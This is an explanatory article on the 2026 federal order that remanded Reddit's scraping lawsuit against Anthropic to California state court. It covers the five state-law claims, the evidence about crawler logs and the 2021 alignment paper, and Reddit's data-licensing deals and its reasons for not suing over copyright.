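# Reddit v. Anthropic: the 2026 ruling that sent the scraping suit back to California state court

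## What did the court decide in Reddit v. Anthropic?

In *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the discussion site Reddit alleges that the AI company Anthropic copied its users' writing without permission to train its Claude models. Reddit filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, in June 2025. A month later, Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that Reddit was in substance complaining of copyright infringement, which only federal courts may hear in the United States. Judge Trina Thompson of the federal court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court at the end of March 2026.

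Her order settles only which court hears the case. It leaves the state court to decide whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges, whether that was unlawful, and what Anthropic would owe for it.

### The companies and the technology

Reddit opened in 2005 and hosts hundreds of thousands of "subreddits", forums that each have their own subject and volunteer moderators. People post under pseudonyms and vote each other's contributions up or down. In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), the brief asking to send the case back to state court, Reddit puts its audience at more than 100 million people a day.

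Anthropic makes Claude, a chatbot and the family of models behind it. A group of former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started the company (Ghaffary, 2025, *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data*). Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to weighing a public purpose alongside profit.

A federal court can hear a dispute under state law if the two sides come from different states and enough money is at stake. Reddit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations with their main offices in San Francisco, so they don't meet the first condition. Anthropic could therefore get into federal court only by showing that the case depended on federal law.

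Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to write by being trained to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Much of the text used to train such models comes from the web. Developers often obtain it by scraping, which means collecting a website's content in bulk with automated software, usually called a bot or crawler. The crawler requests one page after another, much as a person's browser would, and saves what it receives. Training comes later and can happen on different machines, long after the last page request. Much of the argument in this case is about whether the visit to the site, the copying, or both should matter legally.

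Reddit's pages are attractive for AI training because they contain ordinary people's conversations about nearly everything, and because the votes roughly show which answers readers preferred.

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that tells bots which pages they may not fetch, but a bot can ignore the file and load those pages anyway. A site can also prohibit bots in its terms of use. Reddit's User Agreement forbids scraping and commercial use of its content without its consent. Reddit grants that consent for a fee, and Google and OpenAI have signed licences, but Anthropic has not.

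### The five claims

Reddit filed its complaint on 4 June 2025. PPC Land reported that it asks for damages and an injunction, a court order that would make Anthropic stop. Reddit mainly alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said publicly in July 2024 that it was no longer crawling Reddit. Anthropic replied that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

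What set the suit apart, as O'Brien (2025) noted on the day of filing, was that Reddit did not allege copyright infringement, the usual complaint against AI companies. All five of its claims rest on California law. One is for breach of contract, one is for unjust enrichment, two are for torts (civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract between the parties) and one comes from a statute:

- Breach of contract. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the User Agreement by using the site, and broke it by scraping and by putting the content to commercial use.
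- Unjust enrichment. This means keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to have paid for. Reddit pleads it as a fallback to the contract claim.
- Trespass to chattels. "Chattels" are movable property, and the tort is wrongful interference with somebody else's. The property here is Reddit's servers, whose capacity the bots allegedly used up.
- Tortious interference with contract. This means knowingly disrupting a contract between two other parties. Reddit has made promises to its own users about their privacy and their deleted posts, and it alleges that Anthropic got in the way of its keeping them.
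- Unfair competition. Section 17200 of the California Business and Professions Code bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts. Reddit alleges all three, and its example of fraud is Anthropic's statement that it had stopped scraping.

### Removal

A defendant sued in state court may move the case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there originally. This is called removal. The defendant files a notice and the case moves without prior permission, so a plaintiff who wants to return to state court must then object. If the federal judge finds that the case does not belong in federal court, she sends it back, which is called remand.

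Anthropic filed its notice of removal on 3 July 2025, and the case became No. 3:25-cv-05643 in federal court. The notice relied on preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, each state could create its own version of copyright, and a plaintiff who would lose under the federal statute could relabel the claim as a state one. Anthropic argued that Reddit had done this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) quotes the notice, in which Anthropic said the rights Reddit asserted were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright".

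Accounts differ on how many of Reddit's claims Anthropic argued were preempted. Loeb & Loeb's case note, *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), says Anthropic argued that all five were. The passage Reddit quotes from the notice of removal covers only four, omitting trespass to chattels. Anthropic needed to win on only one, because a federal court with jurisdiction over one claim can usually hear the related state-law claims too.

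Reddit based its motion on the difference between ordinary and complete preemption. Preemption is normally a defence that the defendant raises in whatever court the case is already in. This is ordinary preemption, and it gives no right to change courts. Removal on preemption grounds requires complete preemption, a rare form in which federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that a state-law claim about it counts as a federal claim from the start.

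The choice of court mattered to both sides because it was tied to whether Anthropic could argue fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. AI companies have had some success with this defence in lawsuits over books. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that it applies to copyright claims, not contract claims. Anthropic could therefore hope to use its best argument if Reddit's claims were really about copyright, but that argument might never come up if they were really about a broken agreement.

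### From the failed mediation to the order

On the day of the removal, Reddit and Anthropic jointly asked the federal court to pause the case while they tried to settle, and the court agreed on 7 July 2025. They met with a mediator on 1 August but did not reach a deal.

Reddit filed its motion to remand on 29 August. It asked the judge to return the case and to make Anthropic pay the costs of the detour. The motion compares Anthropic to somebody who takes books from a shop without paying: whether that is allowed is one question, and whether a company may train a model on books it acquired lawfully is another. Reddit said it was asking only the first. (The motion gives the date of the original complaint as 25 January 2019, which is a slip. Anthropic did not exist then.)

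Anthropic filed its opposition in September 2025. It argued that giving the claims state-law names did not change what the suit was about. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes it as calling those names "mere labels".

Reddit had asked for a hearing on 10 October before Judge Susan Illston. The court then reassigned the case to Judge Thompson, who held the hearing more than five months after the requested date.

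On 20 March 2026, the judge issued a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that some judges give lawyers before a hearing so they know what to argue against. She wrote that copyright might well cover Reddit's kind of content, but that none of the claims "seeks to vindicate rights equivalent to those protected by copyright". MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026) quoted the passage the same day.

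At the hearing on 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, tried to change the judge's mind. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026), the two sides argued over whether a ban on scraping in a website's terms is enough to make a claim something other than a copyright claim. Tangri argued that scraping is copying, and the judge pressed him on it. As Rijo describes the transcript, Anthropic's counsel agreed with her that the User Agreement allows bots onto the site but forbids scraping. This may also have been the point Anthropic wanted to make, though it sounds like a concession and Rijo presents it as one. If bots are free to visit and only scraping is forbidden, then what Reddit forbids looks a lot like copying, and copyright gives control over copying.

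Judge Thompson rejected the argument in a 12-page order signed on Saturday 28 March 2026 and docketed on Monday 30 March. MLex's *Reddit's data scraping lawsuit against Anthropic sent back to California state court* (2026) reported the decision that Monday. Law firms published their notes on it during April, and some accounts wrongly date the ruling to that month.

The order follows the tentative ruling closely. Anthropic met one half of the test because Reddit's posts are the kind of material copyright can protect. It failed the other half on all five claims because the judge found that each depends on something more than copying. She summarized the claims as arising from breaches of contractual limits on "the method and purpose of access", from interference with Reddit's servers and with its privacy promises to users, and from false statements by Anthropic.

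### How much weight the order can bear

Because Anthropic had removed the case, it had to prove that the case belonged in federal court. Under the rule Judge Thompson applied, "any doubt" on that point sends a case back to state court, so a defendant can lose a fight over remand with an argument that could still succeed later as a defence. Judge Thompson went further than the rule required by finding that none of Reddit's claims was equivalent to a copyright claim, rather than relying on doubt.

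She goes further at one point, writing that the court finds the two companies "contractually bound" by the User Agreement. It is safer to read this as saying that Reddit has alleged a contract, and that this contract is different enough from copyright to keep the case out of federal court. Read alone, the phrase looks like a decision on half of the contract claim, but a judge deciding whether to remand a case like this one works from the complaint and the notice of removal. There had been no witnesses or exchange of documents, and, as Rijo notes, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits. Its lawyer made the same point at the hearing, calling Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain".

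Anthropic has since raised preemption again in San Francisco, this time as a defence, in a demurrer (a request to dismiss claims as legally insufficient even if the alleged facts are true). Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) describes nearly two hours of argument before Judge Harold Kahn on 12 August 2026, but no ruling had come to light by early December.

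## What does Reddit say Anthropic did?

Reddit alleges that Anthropic has trained its models on Reddit posts since December 2021, kept sending bots to the site after saying it had stopped, and made a great deal of money from the result without a licence. An Anthropic research paper documents part of this. Most of the rest is allegation from Reddit's complaint, repeated in its August 2025 brief, *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand*. According to the brief, Anthropic's notice of removal added no facts of its own, so this account comes almost entirely from Reddit.

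### The 2021 paper

The oldest piece of evidence is also the most solid. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported experiments on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. All 22 authors worked at Anthropic, and they include its chief executive, Dario Amodei. (Reddit's brief attributes the paper to "more than thirty" people.)

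Some of the experiments used a preference model, a program that scores how much people would like a piece of text. A developer can use those scores to train a chatbot to give replies that people prefer. But the preference model must first learn from human judgements, and good ones are expensive to collect. The researchers therefore tried training it first on public data in which people had already judged each other's writing, such as Reddit votes.

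For each Reddit post, the researchers picked two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. For example, if one reply to a question had 200 upvotes and another had 15, the model would be given the question with each reply and trained to score the first higher. This produced 1.1 million pairs for training, the figure Reddit cites, and another 11,000 for testing. The researchers then split each pair into two simpler good-or-bad comparisons, which doubled the total.

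They took posts only from subreddits they believed had the best data. Their list has 51 entries but names 50 subreddits, because UpliftingNews appears twice. It includes explainlikeimfive, AskHistorians, changemyview, todayilearned, WritingPrompts, personalfinance, relationship_advice and programming. They left out AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, because it overlapped with a set of moral questions used elsewhere in the study.

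Models that had this practice needed fewer human judgements afterwards to reach a given level of accuracy. Reddit quotes this finding in its brief but replaces the two other sources in the original sentence, question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange and edits to Wikipedia, with ellipses. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs and Wikipedia 1.4 million, so Reddit's share of the total was about 13%.

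The paper is good evidence that Anthropic used and valued Reddit posts, but poor evidence that it scraped them. Askell and colleagues don't describe crawling Reddit. They built their datasets from "data dumps found online" and, for Reddit, cite the archive of Pushshift, a third-party project that had already collected the site's posts and comments. Downloading an archive from Pushshift sends no requests to Reddit and uses none of its server capacity. It is also hard to describe the download as a visit to Reddit that made Anthropic a party to the User Agreement.

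The paper's connection to Claude is also indirect. Reddit says this work was the start of training "its future AI chatbot, Claude", but the paper is about research models, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Methods that succeed in research often end up in products, but the paper can't establish whether this dataset did, though Anthropic's internal records could.

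Reddit posts could also have reached the models before preference training, when the models learned from 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text and code. About 220 billion of those tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper doesn't break that portion down by website, but if it included Reddit pages, Anthropic would again have got them from somebody else's copy.

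### The block list and the logs

For the scraping itself, Reddit relies mainly on a public statement by Anthropic and on its own server records.

In July 2024, 404 Media reported that Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, had hit the repair-guide site iFixit a million times in one day. Anthropic responded in a blog post that it gathered publicly available data "via a web crawler". The post left it to website owners to block the bot. The same month, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, accused Anthropic of exploiting Reddit's content. Anthropic's spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told The Verge that Reddit had been "on our block list for web crawling since mid-May" and that the company had not given its crawler any Reddit URLs since then. *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (Courthouse News, 2025) reprints her statement.

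In the brief, Reddit says the statement "admitted Anthropic's prior wrongdoing" and was "demonstrably false" about what Anthropic was doing at the time.

The statement is a narrower admission than that. If Reddit went onto the block list in May, the crawler was presumably free to visit before then, and it probably did. That is close to an admission of crawling, but the case is about whether the crawling was wrongful. Martinez also spoke only about crawling. Courthouse News paraphrases her as saying that Anthropic no longer trained on Reddit, which is a different claim, since a company can stop collecting text and still train on what it already has.

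Reddit cites its audit logs, the records of who requested what from its site, as evidence that the statement was false. It says they contain more than 100,000 entries from Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. The complaint, as Courthouse News quotes it, says the bots "accessed or attempted to access" Reddit. The August brief leaves out the attempts and says the bots accessed it. The difference could be large, because an attempt may be a request that Reddit refused, which would deliver no posts. A bot may also load robots.txt just to check whether it is allowed to crawl the site, and depending on how Reddit counted, those checks could be in the total.

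Refused requests would still help Reddit on one point, because a crawler that really had Reddit on its block list should not have requested its pages at all. But visits in later months don't prove that Martinez's statement was untrue when she made it, since the block could have failed afterwards. Reddit's case would be stronger if the logs showed visits between mid-May and the day she spoke.

The logs are weaker evidence about training, because they can show that Reddit delivered a page but not that Anthropic kept it or put it into a dataset. Bots also fetch pages for search features, or because a chatbot's user has asked about a particular link. The parties may also dispute whose bots these were. A bot gives its own name when it requests a page, and anyone can write one that calls itself ClaudeBot. PPC Land, drawing on research by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that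 Anthropic's crawler lacked a verification method that would make impostors easy to spot. Reddit could respond by matching the requests to internet addresses that Anthropic controlled.

The number is also small for a site with more than 100 million daily users. If the logs run until Reddit sued in June 2025, 100,000 requests come to roughly 300 a day. 404 Media reported that iFixit received ten times that total in a single day. But one Reddit page can hold hundreds of comments, so 100,000 successful requests could still collect a lot of text. The figure seems to be better evidence that Anthropic ignored Reddit's wishes than that it strained Reddit's servers.

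### Robots.txt and other obstacles

Reddit also alleges that the bots got past its defences. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* lists two from the complaint, robots.txt and limits on how many requests Reddit accepts from one internet address. PPC Land adds anomaly detection, software that looks for unusual traffic.

Robots.txt doesn't block anything, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, has called it "a completely voluntary protocol" in a statement quoted by Circuit Bulletin. Ignoring it looks bad for Anthropic mostly because, as Reddit points out, the company publicly says it honours such files.

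Reddit's older robots.txt file makes the point harder to judge for the period before the block. Until May 2024, the file contained the sentence "Our robots.txt file is for search engines", according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Reddit takes this to mean that commercial scrapers could not rely on anything the file allowed. Anthropic could reply that a file addressed to search engines did not tell other bots to stay away.

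A rate limit, by contrast, blocks a bot that exceeds it. Getting around one usually takes deliberate effort, such as spreading requests over many IP addresses. If Reddit can show that Anthropic did this, it would be much stronger evidence of intent than ignoring a text file.

### Delivery costs and deleted posts

Reddit says the visits cost it money. It pays for content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on servers around the world so that the pages load quickly. The bill depends on how much the networks deliver, so each page sent to a bot adds to it. Reddit gives no amount in the brief's account of the facts, and at 300 requests a day the direct cost was probably small. Reddit also says that large-scale scraping "can degrade" the service for users, but it doesn't say that Anthropic's bots slowed the site on any particular day.

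Reddit also makes an allegation about deleted posts, which sometimes concern private matters such as illness, debt or a failing marriage. Companies that license Reddit's data must connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete posts. Anthropic has no licence, so it doesn't receive these notices. TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent* reports that, according to the complaint, Anthropic "refused to engage" when Reddit wanted a licensing agreement.

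Reddit concludes from this that deleted posts "may remain permanently embedded" in Anthropic's servers and models, but the brief does not identify a deleted post that Anthropic still holds. The 2021 paper gives each side some support. The researchers removed deleted comments from their data, which suggests some care. But they were working from a fixed archive, and the procedure they describe would not catch comments deleted after they had prepared the dataset.

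### Claude as a witness

Reddit also uses Claude's answers as evidence. TechSpot describes a screenshot in the complaint that appears to show Claude acknowledging that it learned from Reddit data. PPC Land says Claude's answers pointed to particular subreddits, including explainlikeimfive and WritingPrompts. In the brief, Reddit says Claude "itself confirms" the training.

This is weak evidence, because a language model has no list of its training documents to consult. It writes a plausible answer, and "yes" is plausible because people have written so much online about chatbots learning from Reddit. Both subreddits are on the list in the 2021 paper, which could mean that Claude was trained on them, that it was trained on the paper, or that it just named two famous forums.

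Reddit's other quotation from Claude undermines the first. When asked about deleted posts, Claude said it had no "way to know with certainty" whether particular training data came from deleted sources. Reddit presents this as an admission that Anthropic cannot honour deletions. But if Claude can't tell where its training data came from, its statement that some of it came from Reddit is weak evidence too. Anthropic's dataset records and crawler logs would be far better evidence on both points, and Reddit could ask for them if the case reaches discovery.

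### Anthropic's response

Anthropic has said little in public about these facts. Its promise to "defend ourselves vigorously", which O'Brien reported on the day of the suit, doesn't specify which allegations it disputes. The closest thing to a specific denial is still Martinez's statement about the block list, made almost a year before the suit.

In court, Anthropic has mostly argued about what kind of case this is. In its September 2025 filing, it called Reddit's allegation a "quintessential" copyright claim. It said that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and had therefore "artfully plead its copyright-like claims in contract and tort", as quoted by Bloomberg Government. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2026 demurrer about the alleged copying of publicly available content, according to Daily Journal. It could make both arguments without conceding that the copying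 happened or addressing the logs.

### Which facts support which claim

Reddit uses the same events for several claims, but each claim needs something different from them. The table follows the account in Reddit's brief.

| Claim | What Anthropic allegedly did | What Reddit says resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Accepted the User Agreement by visiting the site, then scraped posts and used them commercially without consent | Lost licence fees, higher server costs, less ability to protect users' privacy |
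| Unjust enrichment | Took for nothing what its competitors pay for | Billions of dollars in gains for Anthropic |
| Trespass to chattels | Sent bots to Reddit's servers beyond what Reddit permitted | Reduced server capacity, with more harm to come if the visits continue |
| Tortious interference with contract | Refused a licence, bypassed the Compliance API, trained without a way to respect deletions, and kept scraping after Reddit objected | Reddit less able to keep its promises to users |
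| Unfair competition | Committed the trespass and the interference, and falsely said it had stopped scraping | Lost licensing opportunities, money and server capacity |

The trespass claim depends most on the logs. The 2021 paper doesn't support it, because the Pushshift download didn't use Reddit's machines. Trespass is also harder to establish if a delivery network's own server supplied a page, because Reddit may have paid for the delivery without the bot using any of Reddit's property.

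Reddit needs the logs for its contract claim too, to show that Anthropic visited and scraped the site. To prove commercial use, Reddit must also connect text from the site to a product Anthropic sells. Its evidence for that so far is the paper and Claude's answers.

The paper is most useful for the unjust enrichment claim, since Anthropic could have benefited from Reddit's posts whoever made the copy. In the complaint, Reddit puts that benefit at "tens of billions of dollars", according to The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $3 billion a year, so Reddit must be counting something besides sales, perhaps the value of the company. Reddit also credits Claude's success only "in part" to Reddit content, in a passage of the complaint quoted by MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly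 Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, and nobody has yet said how large that part is.

The important facts for the interference claim are about deletion. Reddit can already show that Anthropic has no licence and no connection to the Compliance API, but finding even one post that a user deleted and Anthropic kept would strengthen the claim considerably. The fraud part of the unfair competition claim has the narrowest basis: a spokesperson's remark to a reporter, and logs that may or may not contradict it.

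## How does Reddit sell its data, and why did it not sue for copyright infringement?

Reddit makes most of its money from advertising. About a twentieth comes from a category made up mostly of fees for access to its users' posts, and the best-known buyers are Google and OpenAI. Users let Reddit sell this access but keep the copyright in their posts, which largely explains why Reddit sued Anthropic over a contract and the use of Reddit's servers rather than for copyright infringement.

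### From free access to paid licences

For years, outside programs could read Reddit for free through its API (application programming interface), which lets software request data in a structured format instead of loading web pages. Developers used it to build phone apps and moderation tools, and Pushshift used it to build the archive that Anthropic's researchers cited in 2021.

In April 2023, Reddit announced that heavy users of its data would have to pay for access. According to Search Engine Land, it wanted AI companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to be among them. Reddit cut off the Reddit archive Pushshift in May and set a price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests, starting in July. Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year and shut the app down. Thousands of subreddits went private for several days in protest, but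 Reddit kept the charges.

In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit says it lost licence fees, and it dates Anthropic's use of its posts to December 2021. But Reddit wasn't yet asking AI companies to pay then, so it's hard to see what fee it lost before 2023.

Reddit signed its first large data licences in January 2024, just before it sold shares to the public. Its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, put their combined value at $203.0 million over two to three years but did not name the customers. On 22 February 2024, the day Reddit filed the prospectus, Google announced an expanded partnership with Reddit. Neither company gave a price, but 404 Media relayed a Reuters report that Google would pay $60 million a year. If Google signed for three years at that rate, its licence would account for $180 million of the $203.0 million.

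OpenAI's deal followed in May 2024, so the prospectus figure does not include it. According to Fortune (2024), the deal lets OpenAI display Reddit posts and train on them, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit. The companies again did not disclose the price. Sherwood News puts it at $60 million a year, while mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals* cites a press estimate of about $70 million.

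### What the licences earn

Reddit doesn't publish a separate figure for data licensing revenue. It reports "other revenue", which combines content licensing with products it sells directly to users. Quartz (2026) treats the whole category as data licensing, which somewhat overstates Reddit's licensing revenue.

| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1.3 billion | 8.8% |
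| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2.2 billion | 6.4% |
| January to March 2026 | $39 million | $663 million | 5.9% |
| April to June 2026 | $43 million | $805 million | 5.3% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

The annual figures for other revenue come from mythos.one, which takes them from Reddit's filings. The 2025 total comes from Reddit's results announcement (2026), and the 2024 total is calculated from the 69% growth rate stated there. The figures for the latest quarter come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

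Licensing has become a smaller share of Reddit's revenue because advertising has grown faster. Other revenue still rose 35% in the latest quarter from a year earlier. Almost none of this revenue requires Reddit to produce anything new, since users write the posts anyway, so it is probably very profitable.

Reddit's licensing income may not last. At the end of September 2026, according to mythos.one, Reddit had $62.4 million of contracted revenue yet to be earned, mostly from long-term content licences. It expected only $30.5 million of that in 2027, whereas its "other revenue" for the first nine months of 2026 was $130.0 million. Unless the contracted figure leaves out some income, Reddit needs new or renewed licences to keep earning at close to the present rate.

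### The search for better terms

The January 2024 contracts run for two to three years, so they expire between January 2026 and January 2027. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about their next deals. Reddit wanted what it called dynamic pricing, in which it could earn more "as it becomes more vital to AI answers", according to a passage quoted in Media and the Machine's *Reddit’s New AI Licensing Deal Shows How Content Co.s Get Paid Next*.

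Under a flat fee, Google pays the same whether its AI answers draw on Reddit once a day or a million times. Dynamic pricing would raise the payment as that use grew, but Reddit would earn less if it fell. The marketing company Semrush found that ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of its answers to test questions in early August 2025 and in around 10% by mid-September. One analyst attributed the drop to Google's removal of a setting for retrieving 100 search results at once. If Reddit's fee had depended on citations, another company's technical decision could have cut most of it within weeks.

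Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, and her colleagues also want chatbots that use Reddit posts to name the site as the source and send people there. This has become more urgent as fewer people reach Reddit through search engines. According to Rijo, Reddit warned in October 2026 that its daily audience of 130 million could fall by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year. Reddit might therefore accept a lower fee in exchange for more links, in which case the fee alone would understate the licence's value to Reddit.

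No renewal of Google's licence had emerged by the autumn of 2026. On 22 July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described a fall in Reddit's shares after reports that the company would not extend Google's right to train on its posts. Eight days later, Reddit published strong quarterly results but no new licence, and the shares lost 21% the next day, their worst fall since the company went public. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" that went beyond Google and OpenAI, but he wouldn't discuss the status of any new agreements. Investors evidently care more about data licensing than its share of revenue would suggest.

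### What a licensee gets and what it accepts

A licensee gets a continuous feed of posts through Reddit's Data API and a data transfer every quarter, so it doesn't have to collect millions of web pages and extract the text. Google said its access would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. It also said the deal did not change how it used Reddit pages its crawlers could already reach, which suggests it was paying at least partly for the feed and not just for permission to copy.

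In return, the licensee accepts limits on what it may do with the posts. The contracts are not public, so descriptions of these limits come mostly from Reddit. When Reddit filed the suit, UNB reported that its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the limits protect privacy, allow for deletions and prevent misuse. According to LexBlog's summary of the complaint, a licence also lets Reddit restrict the use of sensitive material such as sexually explicit posts.

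If someone describes an illness on Reddit and deletes the post a year later, it disappears from public view on the site, but Google and OpenAI may already have copies. Reddit's Compliance API automatically sends them a notice of the deletion, and each company must then delete the post from its own data. The API only delivers the notice, so Reddit relies on the companies to keep their promise to delete the post, and it can sue for breach of contract if they don't.

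A company without a licence could revisit the site to check whether each post is still there, but that would mean more of the automated visits that Reddit objects to. Reddit says in its complaint, as quoted by MediaPost, that without formal agreements it "cannot ensure that its users' deletion requests are respected".

A licence protects users by getting deleted posts out of stored datasets and later models, but it does not remove them from a model already trained on them. This limit weakens the contrast between Reddit's licensees and Anthropic. In its motion, Reddit claims only that its licences get deleted posts out of "AI training sets". Its complaint that such posts may stay embedded in Anthropic's models could apply equally to a licensed model that finished training before the user deleted the post.

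### Who owns the posts

Reddit can sell access to posts because of the terms its users accept. In a report to California's attorney general, Reddit reproduced the User Agreement that took effect on 16 September 2024. Under that agreement, users "retain any ownership rights" they have in their content but grant Reddit a licence that is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". The right to sublicense lets Reddit pass the permission on to Google or OpenAI, and it owes users nothing when it does because the licence is royalty-free.

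A copyright suit is difficult because Reddit's licence to its users' posts is non-exclusive. Users can give the same permission to anybody else. Somebody who posts a short story in WritingPrompts can also sell it to a magazine or let Anthropic train on it without asking Reddit. If the licence were exclusive, the author would need Reddit's consent.

Section 501(b) of the US Copyright Act gives the right to sue for infringement to "the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right under a copyright". The author of a post qualifies, and so would a publisher with an exclusive licence to reproduce it. A company with a non-exclusive licence may use the work but cannot stop others from using it, so it generally cannot sue them for infringement.

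Reddit could in theory have asked its users for an exclusive licence to their posts. The classified-advertising site Craigslist did this for about three weeks in 2012, when it had people confirm that it was the exclusive licensee of their adverts. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a federal judge in San Francisco let it pursue copyright claims over users' adverts from those weeks but not from other periods. A similar change at Reddit would have come too late for the posts already on the site. It would also have meant telling the people who write and moderate its content for free that they no longer controlled their own work, not long after the protests over the API.

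Reddit could also have claimed copyright in the site as a compilation, because the law can protect an original selection and arrangement of other people's material. But that protection would not extend to the individual posts, and users' votes largely determine the order of the posts.

Even Reddit's users would struggle to sue for copyright infringement, because an American work must normally be registered with the US Copyright Office before its author can sue, and few people register their Reddit comments.

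### What Reddit gained and gave up

Reddit's choice of claims may also keep fair use out of the case. LexBlog sees the strategy as a way of "sidestepping unsettled copyright defenses". Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Reddit wanted to avoid "a pure copyright fight" because copyright claims were harder to prove.

Reddit could not have sued for copyright infringement over nearly all the text at issue, however good its evidence, because it did not own the copyright. The state claims may also have been more attractive because they avoided a fair use defense.

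By not suing for copyright infringement, Reddit also gave up the chance to seek statutory damages. A copyright owner who registers a work in time can ask for these without proving what the copying cost, and they can reach $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Reddit instead has to show what it lost or what Anthropic gained, which is difficult when the licences are secret and the posts are mixed with text from thousands of other sites.

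### Is the pleading artful?

Anthropic says Reddit "artfully plead" its case, turning to contract and tort because it had no copyright to enforce. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by large technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that the suit was "an inartful dodge" and that the federal court should keep it just long enough to dismiss it.

A Reddit spokesperson replied that "this case isn't about copyright at all". Reddit says it is enforcing its conditions for people and bots that use the site, and its privacy promises to users. In the motion, Reddit says it claims no copyright in the data and leaves users free to assert any copyrights they have. It wants Anthropic to pay for benefiting from the platform Reddit built and maintains.

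Both sides can use the fact that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Reddit can argue that it is not disguising a copyright claim, because it has none. Anthropic can respond that this weakens Reddit's position, because winning would give Reddit a power over the posts that Congress gave to their authors.

Reddit's reply is most convincing on the servers and the deletions. A bot can use up server capacity by requesting pages that aren't copyrighted, and a person who deletes a post about an illness is usually worried about privacy rather than copyright. The reply is less convincing on the lost licence fees. Much of what Google and OpenAI paid for was the right to train on the posts, and a fee for permission to copy text looks a lot like a copyright fee. Reddit can respond that it also sells the feed and the deletion notices, which copyright doesn't cover, but it would then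 have to separate their value from the value of the permission.

### Has the suit made the licences worth more?

Most Reddit posts are on public web pages, so a developer will pay for a licence only if scraping them is worse. Scraping costs money, produces messier data than Reddit's feed, and could leave the developer owing damages. To use invented numbers, suppose scraping Reddit costs $5 million a year and the better feed is worth another $10 million. A developer that sees no legal risk would pay up to $15 million a year for a licence. If it expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year on average, it would pay up to $65 million. A suit can therefore raise the price of a licence even if it never reaches a judgment, provided other developers think they could be sued next.

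In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping companies, including SerpApi. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reported that Reddit accused them of what its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called "data laundering". Reddit has also been closing off free substitutes for the data it sells. By August 2025 it had stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, from crawling most of the site. The next month it backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard way for websites to state their prices to AI developers. Columbia Journalism Review noted that no major AI company had yet committed to honouring it.

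Losing the suit could cost Reddit more than the fees Anthropic never paid. If a court held that a company may scrape public posts for training despite the User Agreement, Google and OpenAI could ask for a discount at their next renewal, because they would be paying only for the feed and no longer for protection from a similar suit.

There is little evidence so far that the suit has raised the price of Reddit's data licences. Google and OpenAI signed their original deals more than a year before Reddit sued, so the suit can't explain those terms. Reddit asked for better terms three months after filing, but reportedly because of its importance to AI answers. Its "other revenue" has grown since then, though Reddit has not said how much of the growth came from licences or whether the suit led any customer to agree to pay more.

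The remand in March 2026 removed an early obstacle for Reddit, so any effect of the suit on licensing might have shown up afterwards. Four months later, Reddit had still not announced a new licence. In its filing for the quarter that ended in September, it was still listing as open questions "whether to enter new content licensing deals and whether to renew existing ones", according to mythos.one. The suit may still have helped, because fees might have fallen without it and large companies can take a long time to negotiate. A renewal with Google or OpenAI at a higher price would be better evidence of an effect, but the companies would have to disclose the terms.

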